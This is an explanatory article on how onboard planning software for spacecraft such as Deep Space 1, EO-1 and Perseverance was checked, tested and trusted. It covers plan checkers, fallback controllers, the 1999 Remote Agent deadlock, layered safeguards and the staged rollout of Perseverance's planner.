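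**Expertise.** Chien says that world-class specialists carried out the concurrency analysis for the Curiosity rover. They had to know which details to model and which to leave out so that the analysis would finish. People who write rules for a plan checker need less of this knowledge, but the rules can still be awkward to express in formal logic. Menzies and Pecheur give the example of a rule that a lift's doors must not open more than twice between two floors, which takes four nested "until" operators in temporal logic.

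AI models may be able to write such formulas, but somebody who knows the spacecraft still has to judge whether a formula means what the engineers intended. A library of patterns can make that easier. Menzies and Pecheur describe one by Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett that lets people write most common properties in near-English, which software can translate into logic. Many flight rules fit simple patterns like these, so spacecraft engineers could write and review much of a plan checker's specification themselves.

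## Which failures does a plan check miss?

A plan check misses errors in its own specification, events that the plan did not predict, and faults in the software that carries the plan out. It also cannot help when the planner fails to produce an acceptable plan. Engineers have a remedy for each, but the remedies either add software that must be trusted or reduce what the spacecraft can do.

### Wrong numbers in the specification

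In the battery plan, the checker used a camera heating time of 12 minutes and predicted that the battery would end at 33 Wh, above its 30 Wh floor. If heating really takes 24 minutes and the executive waits for the camera to warm up before taking the image, the heater uses 8 Wh instead of 4, and imaging ends at minute 30, just as the transmission is due to start. The battery then reaches its floor at minute 49 and ends at 29 Wh, so the plan breaks the rule even though it passed the check.

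A checker built from the planner's domain model cannot catch this error, because it uses the same 12-minute figure. A separately written flight rule may not catch it either. "Keep the battery above 30 Wh" is the right rule, but the checker applies it to a wrong prediction of the charge. Many flight rules limit a quantity such as charge, temperature or angle, which the checker has to calculate from durations and power figures. If engineers copy those figures from the planner's model, any errors in them carry over into the checker's prediction, even if the rule was written independently.

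To make the prediction independent too, somebody has to get the heating time from another source, such as a thermal test of the camera. They then have to maintain two sets of figures and investigate every disagreement between them. Even then, both sets may depend on an assumption that nobody wrote down. Bernard and colleagues found Remote Agent's models hard to validate because parts of a model could interact unexpectedly, for instance when they were built under conflicting, unstated assumptions.

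Engineers can also use cautious estimates in the model. *Robust Periodic Planning and Execution for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Pell, Gat and colleagues, 1997) lists conservative estimates of time and resources among the simplifications in Remote Agent's planning model. If the battery model assumed 24 minutes of heating, the checker would reject the original plan, and the planner would have to cut the transmission to, say, 18 minutes. The battery would then end at 31 Wh in the worst case. But whenever heating took only 12 minutes, the battery would end at 35 Wh, and the spacecraft would have transmitted for nearly two minutes less than the original plan safely allowed.

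### When no acceptable plan arrives

A checker cannot make a planner converge, and when it rejects a plan, the spacecraft is left without one. Running the planner again may not help, because a deterministic planner will return the same plan unless part of the request changes, such as the list of goals. A certificate can prove to engineers that no plan can achieve the goals, but the spacecraft still has nothing to carry out.

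Most of the time, the spacecraft can wait in a fallback state. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Fault Protection* (1995) describes the usual one, called safe mode. The spacecraft stops its normal command sequence, switches off equipment it doesn't need and keeps a radio link open. It should be able to stay in safe mode for at least two weeks while people on the ground work out what went wrong.

Waiting for a new plan can still harm the mission. Pell and colleagues give the example of a plan that fails during a comet encounter. If the executive puts the spacecraft into standby, the comet will be out of sight before the planner produces a new one, and the mission will lose all its science from the encounter.

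The policy changes during critical events, such as the engine burn that puts a spacecraft into orbit around a planet. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory guidance then ranks completing the event above the safety of the spacecraft. A simple calculation shows why. Let L be the value of the mission, p the chance that a rejected plan really would have destroyed it, and D the average loss from not carrying out the plan. Running the plan costs pL on average, so it is better to reject it only if:

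p > D/L

During a quiet cruise, waiting a few days might lose a thousandth of the mission's value, so rejecting a plan makes sense even if it has only a 0.2% chance of disaster. During orbit insertion with no second chance, rejecting the plan loses almost as much as a disaster would, so rejection makes sense only if the plan is nearly certain to fail. If there is a backup plan that fails 2% of the time, the expected loss from rejection falls to 2% of the loss from a disaster, and the spacecraft should switch to the backup whenever the original plan has more than a 2% chance of disaster.

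When the Cassini probe entered orbit around Saturn in 2004, its engine burn had to last about 96 minutes, and the onboard computer would switch to a spare engine if the first one shut down early, according to Spaceflight Now. Japan's Akatsuki probe failed to enter orbit around Venus in December 2010. According to a timeline in The Planetary Society's *Akatsuki update*, the probe suddenly lost acceleration and swung off course 152 seconds into its burn. Six seconds later, an emergency action closed a valve and stopped the engine, and the probe entered a safe mode. Fuel pressure had been falling since the burn began, so continuing might have been no better, but the next opportunity was six years away, according to JAXA's *AKATSUKI Venus orbit injection plan to be reviewed* (2010).

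### A simple controller in reserve

In 2001, Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described Simplex, a general design for such backups. In Simplex, a complex program runs the system most of the time, and a simple program that engineers trust takes over when the complex one malfunctions.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one as follows:

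1. Let the fast program rearrange the list, but prevent it from adding, deleting or changing items.
2. Start a timer based on the speed that the fast program is supposed to achieve.
3. If the program finishes in time, check that its output is in order.
4. If it is late or the output is wrong, run the slow program instead.

The output is always correct, even if the "fast program" is a person sorting by hand. Steps 1 and 3 are an ordinary output check. A plan checker lacks the timer and the slow program, which guarantee that an answer arrives. If there is a deadline, the timer has to run out early enough for the slow program to finish before it.

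For a system that moves, it may be impossible to tell whether a single command is correct. Simplex therefore asks whether the simple controller could still recover afterwards. Let V be the set of states from which it can keep the system safe. In state x, the system carries out a command c only if:

next(x, c) ∈ V

A spacecraft could apply the same test to each step of a plan. The 30 Wh floor might be such a margin. If turning the solar panels to the Sun takes 25 Wh, a spacecraft that always keeps more than 30 Wh can abandon its plan at any time and recharge.

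Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller runs sophisticated software, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle. This restriction is one drawback of Simplex, because the normal controller may not use abilities that would take the aircraft outside that range.

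Engineers also have to build the simple controller and show that it works despite the faults they expect, that it always gets to run in time and that the complex program cannot corrupt it. For a planner, this backup could be a stored command sequence that engineers checked before launch. Pell and colleagues report that earlier spacecraft carried such a sequence in case they could no longer receive commands from Earth, but that it could achieve only a small fraction of the mission's goals.

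A fallback that engineers have not verified well can do more harm than the event that triggers it. The NEAR Anomaly Review Board's *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (1999) investigates an aborted burn on a probe that was about to catch up with the asteroid Eros. The probe's software was set to stop a burn if sideways acceleration exceeded 0.10 m/s², in case the engine was pushing the probe the wrong way. The jolt of a normal engine start probably exceeded 0.15 m/s², so the software aborted a good burn within a fraction of a second. A similar jolt had appeared in data from the engine's only previous firing, in July 1997, but nobody had recognised its importance.

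The probe then ran its burn-abort script, which was missing a command. It began to turn in unexpected ways and lost contact with Earth for 27 hours. It fired its thrusters thousands of times and used 29 kg of fuel. Its last line of protection eventually turned it back to face the Sun, and it reached Eros 13 months late with almost no fuel to spare. After more than 128 simulations, the board still could not explain why the onboard software had taken so long to recover.

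### After the plan starts

A plan check predicts what will happen if the spacecraft starts in the expected state and every activity behaves as modeled. Both assumptions can fail. Pell and colleagues point out that the spacecraft's state could change while the Remote Agent planner was working and make a new plan invalid before it began. Once a plan was running, some events were outside the executive's control. For example, it could only wait for a turn to finish. An engine might need up to ten minutes to warm up, and nobody knew the exact time until the engine started.

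For this reason, Pell and colleagues say that both the executive and the planner have to enforce resource limits. In the battery example, the spacecraft could measure its charge at minute 30, before it transmits, and find 49 Wh instead of the predicted 53. Repeating the check from the measured charge would predict 29 Wh at the end of the plan, so the executive could shorten or cancel the transmission 19 minutes before the battery reached its floor. Measuring the charge would reveal the problem even though the checker still has the wrong heating time.

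Checks during execution need reliable measurements. During the second part of the Remote Agent experiment, a message about the state of the ion engine was lost on its way to Remote Agent, so the engine state recorded by the software no longer matched the actual state. The mismatch was harmless. Bernard and colleagues never found out why the message was lost. They say that resending the readings regularly would have avoided the problem, but the team had considered this beyond the scope of the experiment.

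A late check also leaves fewer ways to respond. Before a plan starts, the spacecraft can usually stay where it is. Partway through, it may be turning or firing an engine, and stopping may be dangerous. Engineers therefore need a safe way to abandon the plan at each stage.

Remote Agent's plans gave each activity a range of start times and a range of end times, so that small delays would not force the spacecraft to abandon the plan. If the ion engine failed to start, the executive could retry a few times, as long as it finished before the latest end time. The plan also recorded how activities depended on each other. If the spacecraft had to collect data five minutes after the engine stopped, a delay in stopping the engine also delayed the data collection.

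This flexibility means that a single plan stands for many possible runs, and a check of one run says little about the others. Suppose the battery plan allows heating to last anywhere from 12 to 24 minutes. If h is the heating time in minutes, the final charge in watt-hours is:

60 − 20h/60 − 3 − 20 = 37 − h/3

The charge stays above 30 Wh only if h is less than 21. A checker that tries only the shortest heating time passes the plan, and one that tries the longest rejects it. Trying the longest is enough here because more heating always uses more charge. When several activities affect each other's timings, the worst run may come from intermediate timings. Engineers then need either the checks for flexible plans, which take more computation, or an executive that tests each choice before making it.

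### The deadlock on Deep Space 1

Even a valid plan can fail because of the executive, the software that carries it out. Pecheur, in *Towards Formal Verification of Autonomous Systems*, warns that a correct engine and a correct plan are not enough to make a good system. Pell and colleagues give an example from Remote Agent's design. A plan may require the spacecraft to hold its direction until a turn begins, and the turn to begin when the hold ends. If the executive applies these conditions literally, the hold waits for the turn and the turn waits for the hold. The designers avoided this deadlock by dividing the execution of each activity into stages, but a different deadlock stopped the experiment in flight.

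Remote Agent had been controlling Deep Space 1 since the morning of Monday, 17 May 1999. It had replanned after a simulated camera fault and started the ion engine. At about seven on Tuesday morning, California time, controllers realised that it had not switched the engine off when it should have. The spacecraft and the rest of Remote Agent were healthy, but the executive had stopped making progress through the plan. The controllers sent it simple commands to gather information and then ended the run, which had met about 70% of its objectives.

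By late that afternoon, the team had found the cause. Two of the executive's threads exchanged signals, and each sometimes had to wait for the other. A thread kept a count of the signals it had seen, so that it would not go to sleep if a new one had already arrived. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, reconstruct what went wrong:

1. The first thread compared its count with the current total and found no new signal, so it decided to wait.
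2. Before it went to sleep, the second thread sent a signal.
3. The first thread went to sleep anyway, because it had already made its decision.
4. The second thread then waited for a reply, which the first would send only after waking up.

The programmers could have prevented this by making the comparison and the wait a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt. Without it, the error occurred only if a signal arrived in the brief gap between two instructions. McHale quotes Nicola Muscettola, a computer scientist on the team, as saying that about 3,000 runs on Earth had never produced it. By the rule of thumb for passed tests, 3,000 clean runs rule out only a failure rate above about 1 in 1,000. They do not establish even that limit for the flight, because the order in which threads run depends heavily on the computer and what else it is running.

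No plan check would have caught the error, because it was not in the plan. The executive's own checks offered little protection either, since a sleeping thread cannot detect that it is late. A separate monitor could have checked whether the engine was still running after the latest stop time the plan allowed. The monitor would have to run outside the executive and have authority to shut it down, which would create a new risk of false alarms.

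The team wrote a correction, but the Deep Space 1 project decided not to send it to the spacecraft because there was too little time to test it. Instead, the team designed and tested a new six-hour scenario overnight. The project judged that the deadlock was unlikely to recur in such a short run, and the team prepared a procedure in case it did. On Friday, 21 May, Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives with the faulty code still on board.

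### What the model checker had found

Spin had revealed the same kind of mistake in 1997 in another part of the executive, the code that stops tasks from working against each other. For example, one task may need the camera on while another needs it off. Each task locks the condition it depends on, and whenever something changes, a background program wakes up to check whether the locked conditions still hold.

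The Ames researchers reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model with a small number of tasks. One of the two properties they tested was:

□(condition broken → ◇ tasks informed)

The symbol □ means "at every moment" and ◇ means "eventually", so any task that relies on a broken condition must eventually be notified. The other property required a task to release all its locks before it ends. Spin explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states in each version of the model, in no more than 20 seconds.

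Of the five errors the researchers found, three broke the first property, one broke the second and one only wasted effort by running some code twice. In one of the first three, the background program checked for changes, found none and then went to sleep. If a condition broke after the check but before the program slept, the program missed the change. Two years later, the same gap between checking and sleeping stopped the experiment. The executive's developers said testing would probably not have found these errors.

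According to Havelund and colleagues, this work did not prevent the deadlock in flight because programmers wrote the faulty code after the 1997 study had ended, and because the study was meant to evaluate model checking, not to approve Remote Agent for flight. The researchers had also used their judgement to simplify the code into a model, without proving that the model preserved every error, so even the code they examined could have contained errors they missed.

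After the deadlock, the Remote Agent team gave the Ames researchers the executive's source code. The researchers knew only that the error involved communication between the planner and the executive, and they gave themselves a weekend to find it. One group read the code on Friday and picked out roughly 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday afternoon, it passed them to a second group without pointing to the suspected error. By Sunday morning, the second group had written a small model in Java, which Java PathFinder translated for Spin. Spin reported the deadlock that had happened in flight.

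This is strong evidence that a model checker can confirm such a suspicion quickly, but weaker evidence that it would have found the error without help. Members of both groups had noticed that the code resembled the 1997 mistake, so they knew which part to model. Bernard and colleagues had concentrated their tests on the domain models and exercised the general-purpose software only as a side effect. They recommended formal methods for that software, especially where it runs concurrent tasks.

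### What would verifying the planner have prevented?

Verifying the planner would have prevented some of the specification errors. Comparing the domain model with the requirements can reveal a missing rule before launch, but it would not have corrected the camera's heating time. A proof that assumes the 12-minute heating time would be wrong for the same reason as a plan check that assumes it.

Verifying the planner could help most with failures to produce a plan. Engineers would have to prove not only that the planner is sound but also that it finds a plan within the time allowed whenever one exists. The spacecraft would still need a fallback state for goals that no plan can achieve.

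A verified planner has little advantage over a checked plan when events depart from the plan. Engineers can prove that the planner's plans tolerate a stated range of conditions, such as any heating time up to 24 minutes, but a checker can test a single plan against the same range. Neither method covers conditions outside that range, such as a heater that takes half an hour.

Verifying the planner would not have prevented the deadlock on Deep Space 1 or the faulty script on the asteroid probe. To find the deadlock before flight, engineers would have had to verify the executive, then verify it again when programmers added the code that failed.

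## How did the planners on EO-1 and Perseverance win approval?

The planners on Earth Observing One (EO-1) and Perseverance won approval through extensive testing and through safeguards that could stop a harmful command, including one from the planner. Neither team proved that its planner was sound. The engineers' published accounts don't describe an independent program that checked each whole plan before it ran.

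### Eighty ways to harm a satellite

EO-1's autonomy software analysed images on board to recognise scientific events, retargeted the satellite to observe them and sent only the most valuable data to Earth (Tran, Chien and colleagues, *Safe Agents in Space*, 2005). A planner called CASPER revised the observing plan, and an executive called SCL carried it out. NASA had intended the software as a six-month demonstration, but it worked so well that it ran the mission from 2004 to 2017.

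Engineers held a safety review that, according to Chien, covered more than 80 ways incorrect operation could harm the spacecraft. Because a review like this starts from the possible damage, engineers don't have to predict how the planner will go wrong. They can ask what would prevent each kind of damage, whether the bad command came from software or a person.

On EO-1, five layers could each enforce a flight rule: the operating procedures, the planner, the executive, the basic flight software and the hardware. For example, if a rule prohibited pointing a camera at the Sun, operators could avoid requesting such an image, the planner's domain model could exclude the turn, the executive could not start it, the flight software could reject the command, and a cover could close over the lens. Chien credits this layered design with making operations reliable.

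The engineers also tested the software in many scenarios. They began with expected inputs, then tried extreme and random ones, and finally varied what happened while a plan was running. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) describes the validation as mainly informal, which in this field means reviews, code inspections and safety analysis rather than proofs.

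### How independent were the generated checks?

Because a program generated the executive's checks from the planner's own descriptions, they were independent of the planner in some ways but not in others. Suppose that an image needs 2 gigabytes of free space on the data recorder, and that the planner's description includes this condition:

- **The planner has a bug** and schedules an image when it expects only 1 gigabyte to be free. The executive refuses to take the image, because it tests the condition with different code.
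- **The recorder fills up faster than predicted.** The plan was valid when CASPER wrote it, but the executive can still refuse the image if it measures the free space just before starting.
- **The description is wrong**, and the image really needs 3 gigabytes. The planner and the executive both accept it with 2 gigabytes free.
- **The condition is missing.** The translator has nothing to translate, so there is no check.

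Automatic translation keeps the checks up to date. If engineers correct the description, they can generate new checks from it, whereas they might forget to update handwritten ones. But they have to trust the translator, which could leave out a condition or translate it wrongly.

A rough calculation shows how much protection is lost when the planner and the generated check share a description. Suppose each of the five layers has a 1 in 10 chance of letting a particular harmful command through, independently of the others. All five would fail together 1 time in 100,000. If the rule against the command is missing from the shared description, the planner and the generated check both let it through. Only three layers remain, and the chance rises to 1 in 1,000. If the check in the executive were written separately, four layers would remain and the chance would be 1 in 10,000. Real layers are less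 independent, because the same people may have overlooked the same hazard in several of them.

Most of EO-1's anomalies came from systems-engineering problems, which often come from a wrong assumption about how parts of a spacecraft work together. This suggests that shared mistakes mattered. Chien does not report how often the generated checks stopped a bad command, so it is hard to know how much they contributed to 13 years of reliable operation.

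NASA used CASPER again on IPEX, a small satellite that flew for 14 months in 2013 and 2014 to demonstrate onboard image processing. The engineers followed the same process as for EO-1 but had less to check. IPEX did not actively control where it pointed, so its operating constraints were simpler. Its flight computer also ran Linux, so tests on an ordinary workstation were much closer to flight conditions.

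### What Perseverance's planner may decide

Perseverance originally followed a master sequence, a list of commands with fixed times for every activity, sleep period and heating period. Since 5 October 2023, operators have instead sent a plan file that lists the activities they want, with priorities, permitted times and constraints. The rover's On Board Planner schedules these activities, as well as when the rover sleeps and when it heats its motors and instruments.

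Like the master sequence before it, the planner starts command sequences that people have prepared. It doesn't write the commands for a drive or an image. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, a talk about the rollout, describes how the team reassured the rover's scientists that the planner would only adjust the times of their activities, within limits they set. The AI that chose the route for a drive in December 2025, described in JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), is a separate system.

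The planner builds a schedule as follows:

1. Take the highest-priority activity that it has not yet considered.
2. Start with the times at which the operators allow the activity to run.
3. Remove any times that would break a constraint, such as a limit on battery charge or peak power, or a rule that another activity must finish first.
4. Place the activity at one of the remaining times, along with any heating it needs. If no time remains, leave it out.
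5. Go back to step 1, without moving anything already in the schedule.

Computer scientists call this a greedy algorithm. It doesn't check how a placement will affect later activities or backtrack to correct a poor choice.

Suppose activity A has the higher priority, takes 30 minutes and can run at any time between 10:00 and 12:00. Activity B takes an hour and must finish by 11:15. If the planner places A at 10:00, B can't start until 10:30 and would finish 15 minutes late, so the planner leaves B out. A planner that could backtrack would move A to 11:00 and fit B in before it.

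In return, the planner needs much less computing time. With 20 activities and ten possible start times for each, it considers at most 200 placements, while an exhaustive search could require checking 10²⁰ combinations. This matters because the planner shares the rover's slow processor with about 90 other tasks, some of them critical. Gaines (2025), in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*, reports that in the first year each scheduling run took six seconds on average and that the software used only 4 megabytes of memory.

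Operators can often avoid the greedy method's worst results by changing priorities or permitted times. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) describes a plan to use scheduling tools on the ground to predict what the onboard planner would do with a given plan file. The ground and onboard schedulers use the same core algorithm, which makes the predictions more accurate but also a poor check on the algorithm, because a mistake in it would affect both.

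### Was the simple planner easier to test?

The team ruled out backtracking mainly to save computing time. Reich and Chien (2025) say in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* that estimates of the effort needed to verify different algorithms also influenced design decisions.

Because the planner takes time to run, it can't schedule a new activity to start in the next few moments, so it leaves a buffer called the commit window. The team developed a way to predict how long each run would take and adjust the window to match. They judged that the gain did not justify the extra software and testing, so the planner flew with a fixed window.

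The planner would also have used a numerical search to work out when to start heating a device, but the team replaced it with a lookup table, which always gives an answer in constant time. This helped prove that the planner always terminates, because the proof depends on a limit to the work in each part of the algorithm.

The greedy method probably also made failures easier to diagnose. Remote Agent's testers spent most of their diagnosis time on cases where the planner had searched for hours and returned nothing. Perseverance's planner returns a schedule even if it has to leave activities out, and an engineer can look for the step where an activity lost its last possible time. Reich and Chien describe a tool for this that reruns the scheduling code on the ground with the starting conditions from the flight and records every step.

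A greedy planner can still be hard to predict. In the example above, B fits if A takes 15 minutes but not if it takes 16. A small change in one activity can therefore remove another from the plan, which may free time or energy for a third. The planner's simplicity made each run easier to explain, but engineers still had a very large number of possible runs to test.

### A check just before each activity

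A second program, the plan controller, carries out the schedule and can adjust it. The planner can take tens of seconds to produce a new schedule, but activities have to start within a couple of seconds of their scheduled times, so the controller runs about once a second.

Before an activity starts, the controller checks whether the activities it depends on have reached the required state and whether the rover has the necessary resources. If an activity isn't ready, perhaps because a motor is colder than predicted, the controller delays it. If the delay gets too long, the controller vetoes the activity and the planner tries to find another time for it.

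This check uses current measurements, so it can catch problems that did not exist when the planner wrote the schedule. However, it tests one activity at a time, so it cannot replace a check of the whole plan. Suppose the battery holds 49 Wh and must stay above 30 Wh. A transmission that uses 15 Wh can start, because it would leave 34 Wh. If a more important observation that needs 10 Wh comes next, it cannot start, because it would leave only 24 Wh. A check of the whole plan would have revealed this conflict while the rover could still skip the transmission. On Perseverance, only the planner takes later activities into account.

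The controller also uses the planner's constraints, so if operators enter the wrong dependency between two activities, the planner and the controller will both follow it.

The flight software beneath the planner provides more independent protection. Gaines explains that the safeguards that protect the rover from human command errors also apply to the planner. They include checks on whether activities can run together, and monitors for power use, battery charge and temperature. To put the rover to sleep, the planner sends a request through the same program that handles sleep commands from Earth. That program checks that the sleep won't interfere with a communication window, and the planner cannot change those windows.

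These safeguards are more independent of the planner than EO-1's generated checks, because engineers built them for a rover without an onboard planner and didn't derive them from the planner's description of the activities. But many of them respond only to something that is already happening. A battery monitor, for example, can react when the charge is low, but it can't detect in the morning that the day's schedule will use too much energy.

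The team also added fault monitors for battery charge and for "plan errors". Gaines does not explain which plan errors the second monitor detects, so it is unclear how similar that monitor is to a plan checker.

### What the engineers tested

The engineers did most of their testing in 2022, after the rover had spent more than a year on Mars. Parjan and Gaines report that the campaign for the first release covered 154 requirements in 32 verification activities, each a group of related test cases. The team found 57 anomalies and resolved them all. Reich and Chien give slightly different totals, with 35 verification activities, 182 test cases, 139 requirements and guidance items, and 59 problem reports.

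The engineers used four test systems:

| Test system | What was real | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Plansim | The planner's software | Developing test cases quickly |
| Workstation simulator | All the flight software | Most of the formal tests |
| Mission testbed | Flight software and flight computer | Tests of timing and some heating |
| Rover on Earth | Nearly everything | Driving, imaging and other complete activities |

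Most test cases for Perseverance's planner targeted one capability, such as managing the battery or waking the rover, whereas engineers had tested EO-1 and IPEX mostly with whole scenarios. Reich and Chien argue that scenarios alone were not enough for Perseverance, because the rover is much more complex than a satellite, its activities are less predictable, and conditions vary more on Mars than in orbit.

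Unlike Remote Agent's testers, the team also had records of hundreds of days of real operations. The engineers converted plans that the rover had carried out between sols (Martian days) 100 and 600 and reran them in simulation with the planner in control. They dropped a planned campaign of formal tests with random variations because they now had real plans and data. Reich and Chien say that the random tests would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing.

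These replays represented real conditions better than invented test cases would have. But operators had written the old plans for a rover that ran activities at fixed times, and they would probably plan differently once the software could use spare time and energy. Engineers were also still repairing the planner during the campaign, so the replays don't support a precise estimate of its failure rate.

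### Who decided whether a test had passed?

An engineer served as the main test oracle, checking the warnings, event records and simulated telemetry after each test for anything unexpected. Reviewers then had to approve the results. The team automated much of the surrounding work, including test set-up and parts of the telemetry analysis, but Parjan and Gaines do not describe an automatic checker that compared every schedule with a separate set of requirements.

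An engineer can notice odd behaviour that nobody thought to write a rule about. But an engineer looking for the effect of a failed activity may miss a brief violation of a power limit elsewhere in the schedule. Remote Agent's plan checker applied all its conditions to every plan, whatever the test was about.

One published test case shows how the engineers worked. It has five activities, A to E, some of which depend on how others end:

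| Activity | Condition for running | Result after A fails |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Fails |
| B | None | Finishes |
| C | A succeeded and B finished | Leaves the schedule |
| D | C finished or is not in the schedule | Runs |
| E | D finished or is not in the schedule | Runs |

All five were in the schedule at the start. The engineer then sent a command that made A fail. C's condition has two parts joined by "and", so it became false even though B finished, and the planner removed C. D's condition has two parts joined by "or", and the second was now true, so D could run, followed by E.

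The planner passed the test because it did what the engineers had predicted. If D had depended on C finishing, and E on D finishing, removing C would also have stopped D and E, and the rover would have lost three activities besides the one that failed. The engineers tested this pattern because the rover's driving team intended to use it.

This test examined the first link in the chain from engine to spacecraft, which is whether the software enforces the constraints it receives. It could not show whether operators would choose the right constraints. If D were a picture of the place where C's drive was supposed to end, the same condition would let the rover take a useless picture after the drive had dropped out of the plan, even though the planner was working correctly.

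A related requirement covers conditions that refer to nonexistent activities. Suppose B may run only if activity X "has not been scheduled", but there is no X in the current plan or the previous two. The condition is true in ordinary logic, but the planner treats it as false and leaves B out. A mistyped activity number therefore prevents an activity from running instead of allowing it. A separate plan checker for Perseverance would need to follow the same convention, or its results would differ from the planner's on which activities could run.

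### When a flight rule replaced a repair

Parjan and Gaines explain that the engineers sometimes responded to an anomaly with a workaround, such as a new flight rule for the operators, instead of correcting the software. They don't say how often this happened.

Heating caused several of the most serious anomalies. Motors and instruments need different amounts of heating depending on the time of day, neighbouring activities can share it, and some heating continues while the rover's main computer sleeps. If the planner were to make a mistake when two activities used the same heater less than ten minutes apart, for example, engineers could repair the code and rerun the failed test and many others, or they could tell operators always to leave a longer gap.

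The flight rule takes less work than changing the planner and avoids introducing a new bug, but it leaves the planner safe for fewer inputs. Operators or their software have to check every plan file against the rule before uplink. The rule is a weaker safeguard if the dangerous combination can also arise on Mars, for instance when a delay moves two activities closer together, because it then has to prevent every such delay from causing harm.

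### Giving the planner control in stages

The team introduced the planner gradually. Waldram describes three trials on Mars between May and July 2023:

1. The planner controlled the rover for about 30 minutes with dummy activities that did not move any mechanisms. It started activities early and late and stopped ones that ran too long.
2. The planner managed communication windows, sleep and heating, still with dummy activities.
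3. The planner ran a full sol of real science and engineering work.

These trials tested whether simulation results would hold on the real rover. In August 2023, the mission team rehearsed normal operations for two weeks, running the plans on the rover on Earth. They met every objective for the rover's activities except heating that continued from one plan into the next, which they met only in part. More than 150 staff attended training sessions, and for about six months a planner specialist joined the teams that prepared plans and reviewed results.

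At first the planner could change when activities ran and how long they took, but not their order. A later release let it reorder activities and add optional ones when the rover had spare energy. The team never switched on some features it had built, including one for making better use of data storage. Waldram says the benefits did not outweigh the effort, which included verification. As long as nothing can switch a feature on by accident, leaving it off gives engineers less to verify and requires no change to the code.

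### What happened on Mars

Chien reports that by 25 September 2025 the planner had run 384 plans over 656 sols and completed 10,688 scheduling cycles, an average of about 16 per sol and 28 for each plan that operators sent. In earlier flight records, Reich and Chien found between 5 and 55 cycles in a sol. By December 2025, according to Chien, the totals had passed 400 plans, 700 sols and 20 kilometres of driving.

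The reported failures mostly led to lost activities and did not put the rover in danger. Gaines counts five anomalies in the first year that involved flaws in the planner's software. Two led to a lost activity. In one case, the planner failed to schedule the activity, partly because of a software flaw, and in the other, the rover rejected a plan file that had arrived by an unusual route.

Waldram's broader count finds 25 anomaly reports connected with the new way of operating, out of 159 for the whole mission since October 2023. Six involved failed activities. Waldram attributes 3.5 of these to heating, 1.5 to other planner software and one to a process on the ground, apparently using halves for shared causes. Some of the heating problems began with new scripts on the ground, whose output people still had to review by hand.

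A plan checker would not have prevented most failures of this kind, because a schedule that leaves out an activity can still satisfy every safety rule. A checker would also accept schedules that are safe but wasteful. For example, the planner must not charge the battery beyond 99.999%, so it keeps the rover's computer awake. Waldram notes that this drains the battery more than letting the computer sleep while resistors burn off the excess.

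The team never returned to the old master sequences because of an anomaly. It used them again only while the Sun blocked communication with Mars and during a software update. This is good but limited evidence that the planner is dependable. If none of the 10,688 cycles produced a harmful schedule, and if the cycles were independent and representative, the rate of harmful schedules would be below about 1 in 3,600 with 95% confidence. At 16 cycles per sol, that rate would still mean a harmful schedule about every 220 sols. The cycles are also far from independent, since many revise the same day's plan. And the lower layers could have stopped a harmful schedule without anyone counting it as a planning failure.

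The planner has helped the mission. In its first year it added nearly 800 metres of driving, including 75 metres in a single drive. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96% of optional activities succeeded, adding about 7.7% to the activities operators had directly requested. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) say in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that the rover's idle time has fallen significantly.

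Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a paper's finding that the planner raised science productivity by more than 10%. The figure for optional activities is lower, but the two are compatible because the planner also saves whole days. Chien considers saving days the more valuable benefit. A rover that ends the day with more charge needs fewer days just to recharge, so it finishes a long series of observations sooner. Much of this evidence comes from people who built or run the planner, and it is hard to know exactly what the rover would have done without it.

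### Which strategy did each mission use?

Both missions combined the two strategies in different proportions. EO-1 relied more on checks during operation. Its executive tested activities against conditions from the planner's own descriptions. Perseverance relied more on evidence about the planner. Its engineers tested individual capabilities in detail, kept the algorithm simple and increased the planner's authority only after trials on Mars. The rover also checks each activity before it starts, but it does so using the constraints in the plan file.

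The engineers on both missions won approval without showing that every plan would be safe. They accepted that some plans might be wrong and limited what a wrong plan could do. This was easier for Perseverance than for a planner that chooses its own actions, because people still write the command sequences and the older safeguards still apply to those sequences.

An independent plan checker could test the whole schedule before the spacecraft begins to follow it, which neither mission seems to have done. Computing power would probably not be the main obstacle on Perseverance, because the planner builds a schedule in about six seconds and replaying a finished one should take less. But most failures so far have been missing activities, so the flight record gives the team little reason to build a checker that would mainly protect against harmful schedules.

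## Why has onboard planning stayed rare?

Onboard planning has stayed rare mainly because few missions needed it enough to justify the cost. A large part of that cost is assurance, the work of showing that the software is safe to use. But assurance was probably not the main obstacle, because space agencies have flown other complex autonomous software when a mission depended on it.

### The record since 1999

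The clearest cases of a planner choosing or timing a spacecraft's activities on board are four NASA missions in 27 years:

| Spacecraft | Period of use | What the planner did |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Space 1 | About 35 hours in May 1999 | Planned engine firings and asteroid pictures |
| Earth Observing One | 2004 to 2017 | Revised the observing plan after scientific events |
| IPEX | December 2013 to January 2015 | Planned activities for an image-processing test |
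| Perseverance | Since October 2023 | Times activities, sleep and heating |

Aerospace America calls Perseverance's planner the first autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet. The table may omit some spacecraft, because companies and military agencies publish little about their satellites' software.

European missions have given satellites some of the same freedom. The European Space Agency launched PROBA-1, a small technology satellite, in 2001. Given a target's location, it can work out for itself how to turn and when to take the picture. The German space agency DLR chose a more cautious design for VAMOS, an experiment on the BIROS satellite, which launched in 2016. People on the ground prepared the timeline and some optional extensions, and the satellite could decide whether to use them. China's Gaofen Multi-Mode imaging satellite, launched in 2020, also has onboard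 task planning, but outsiders can't easily establish how much it decides in routine use.

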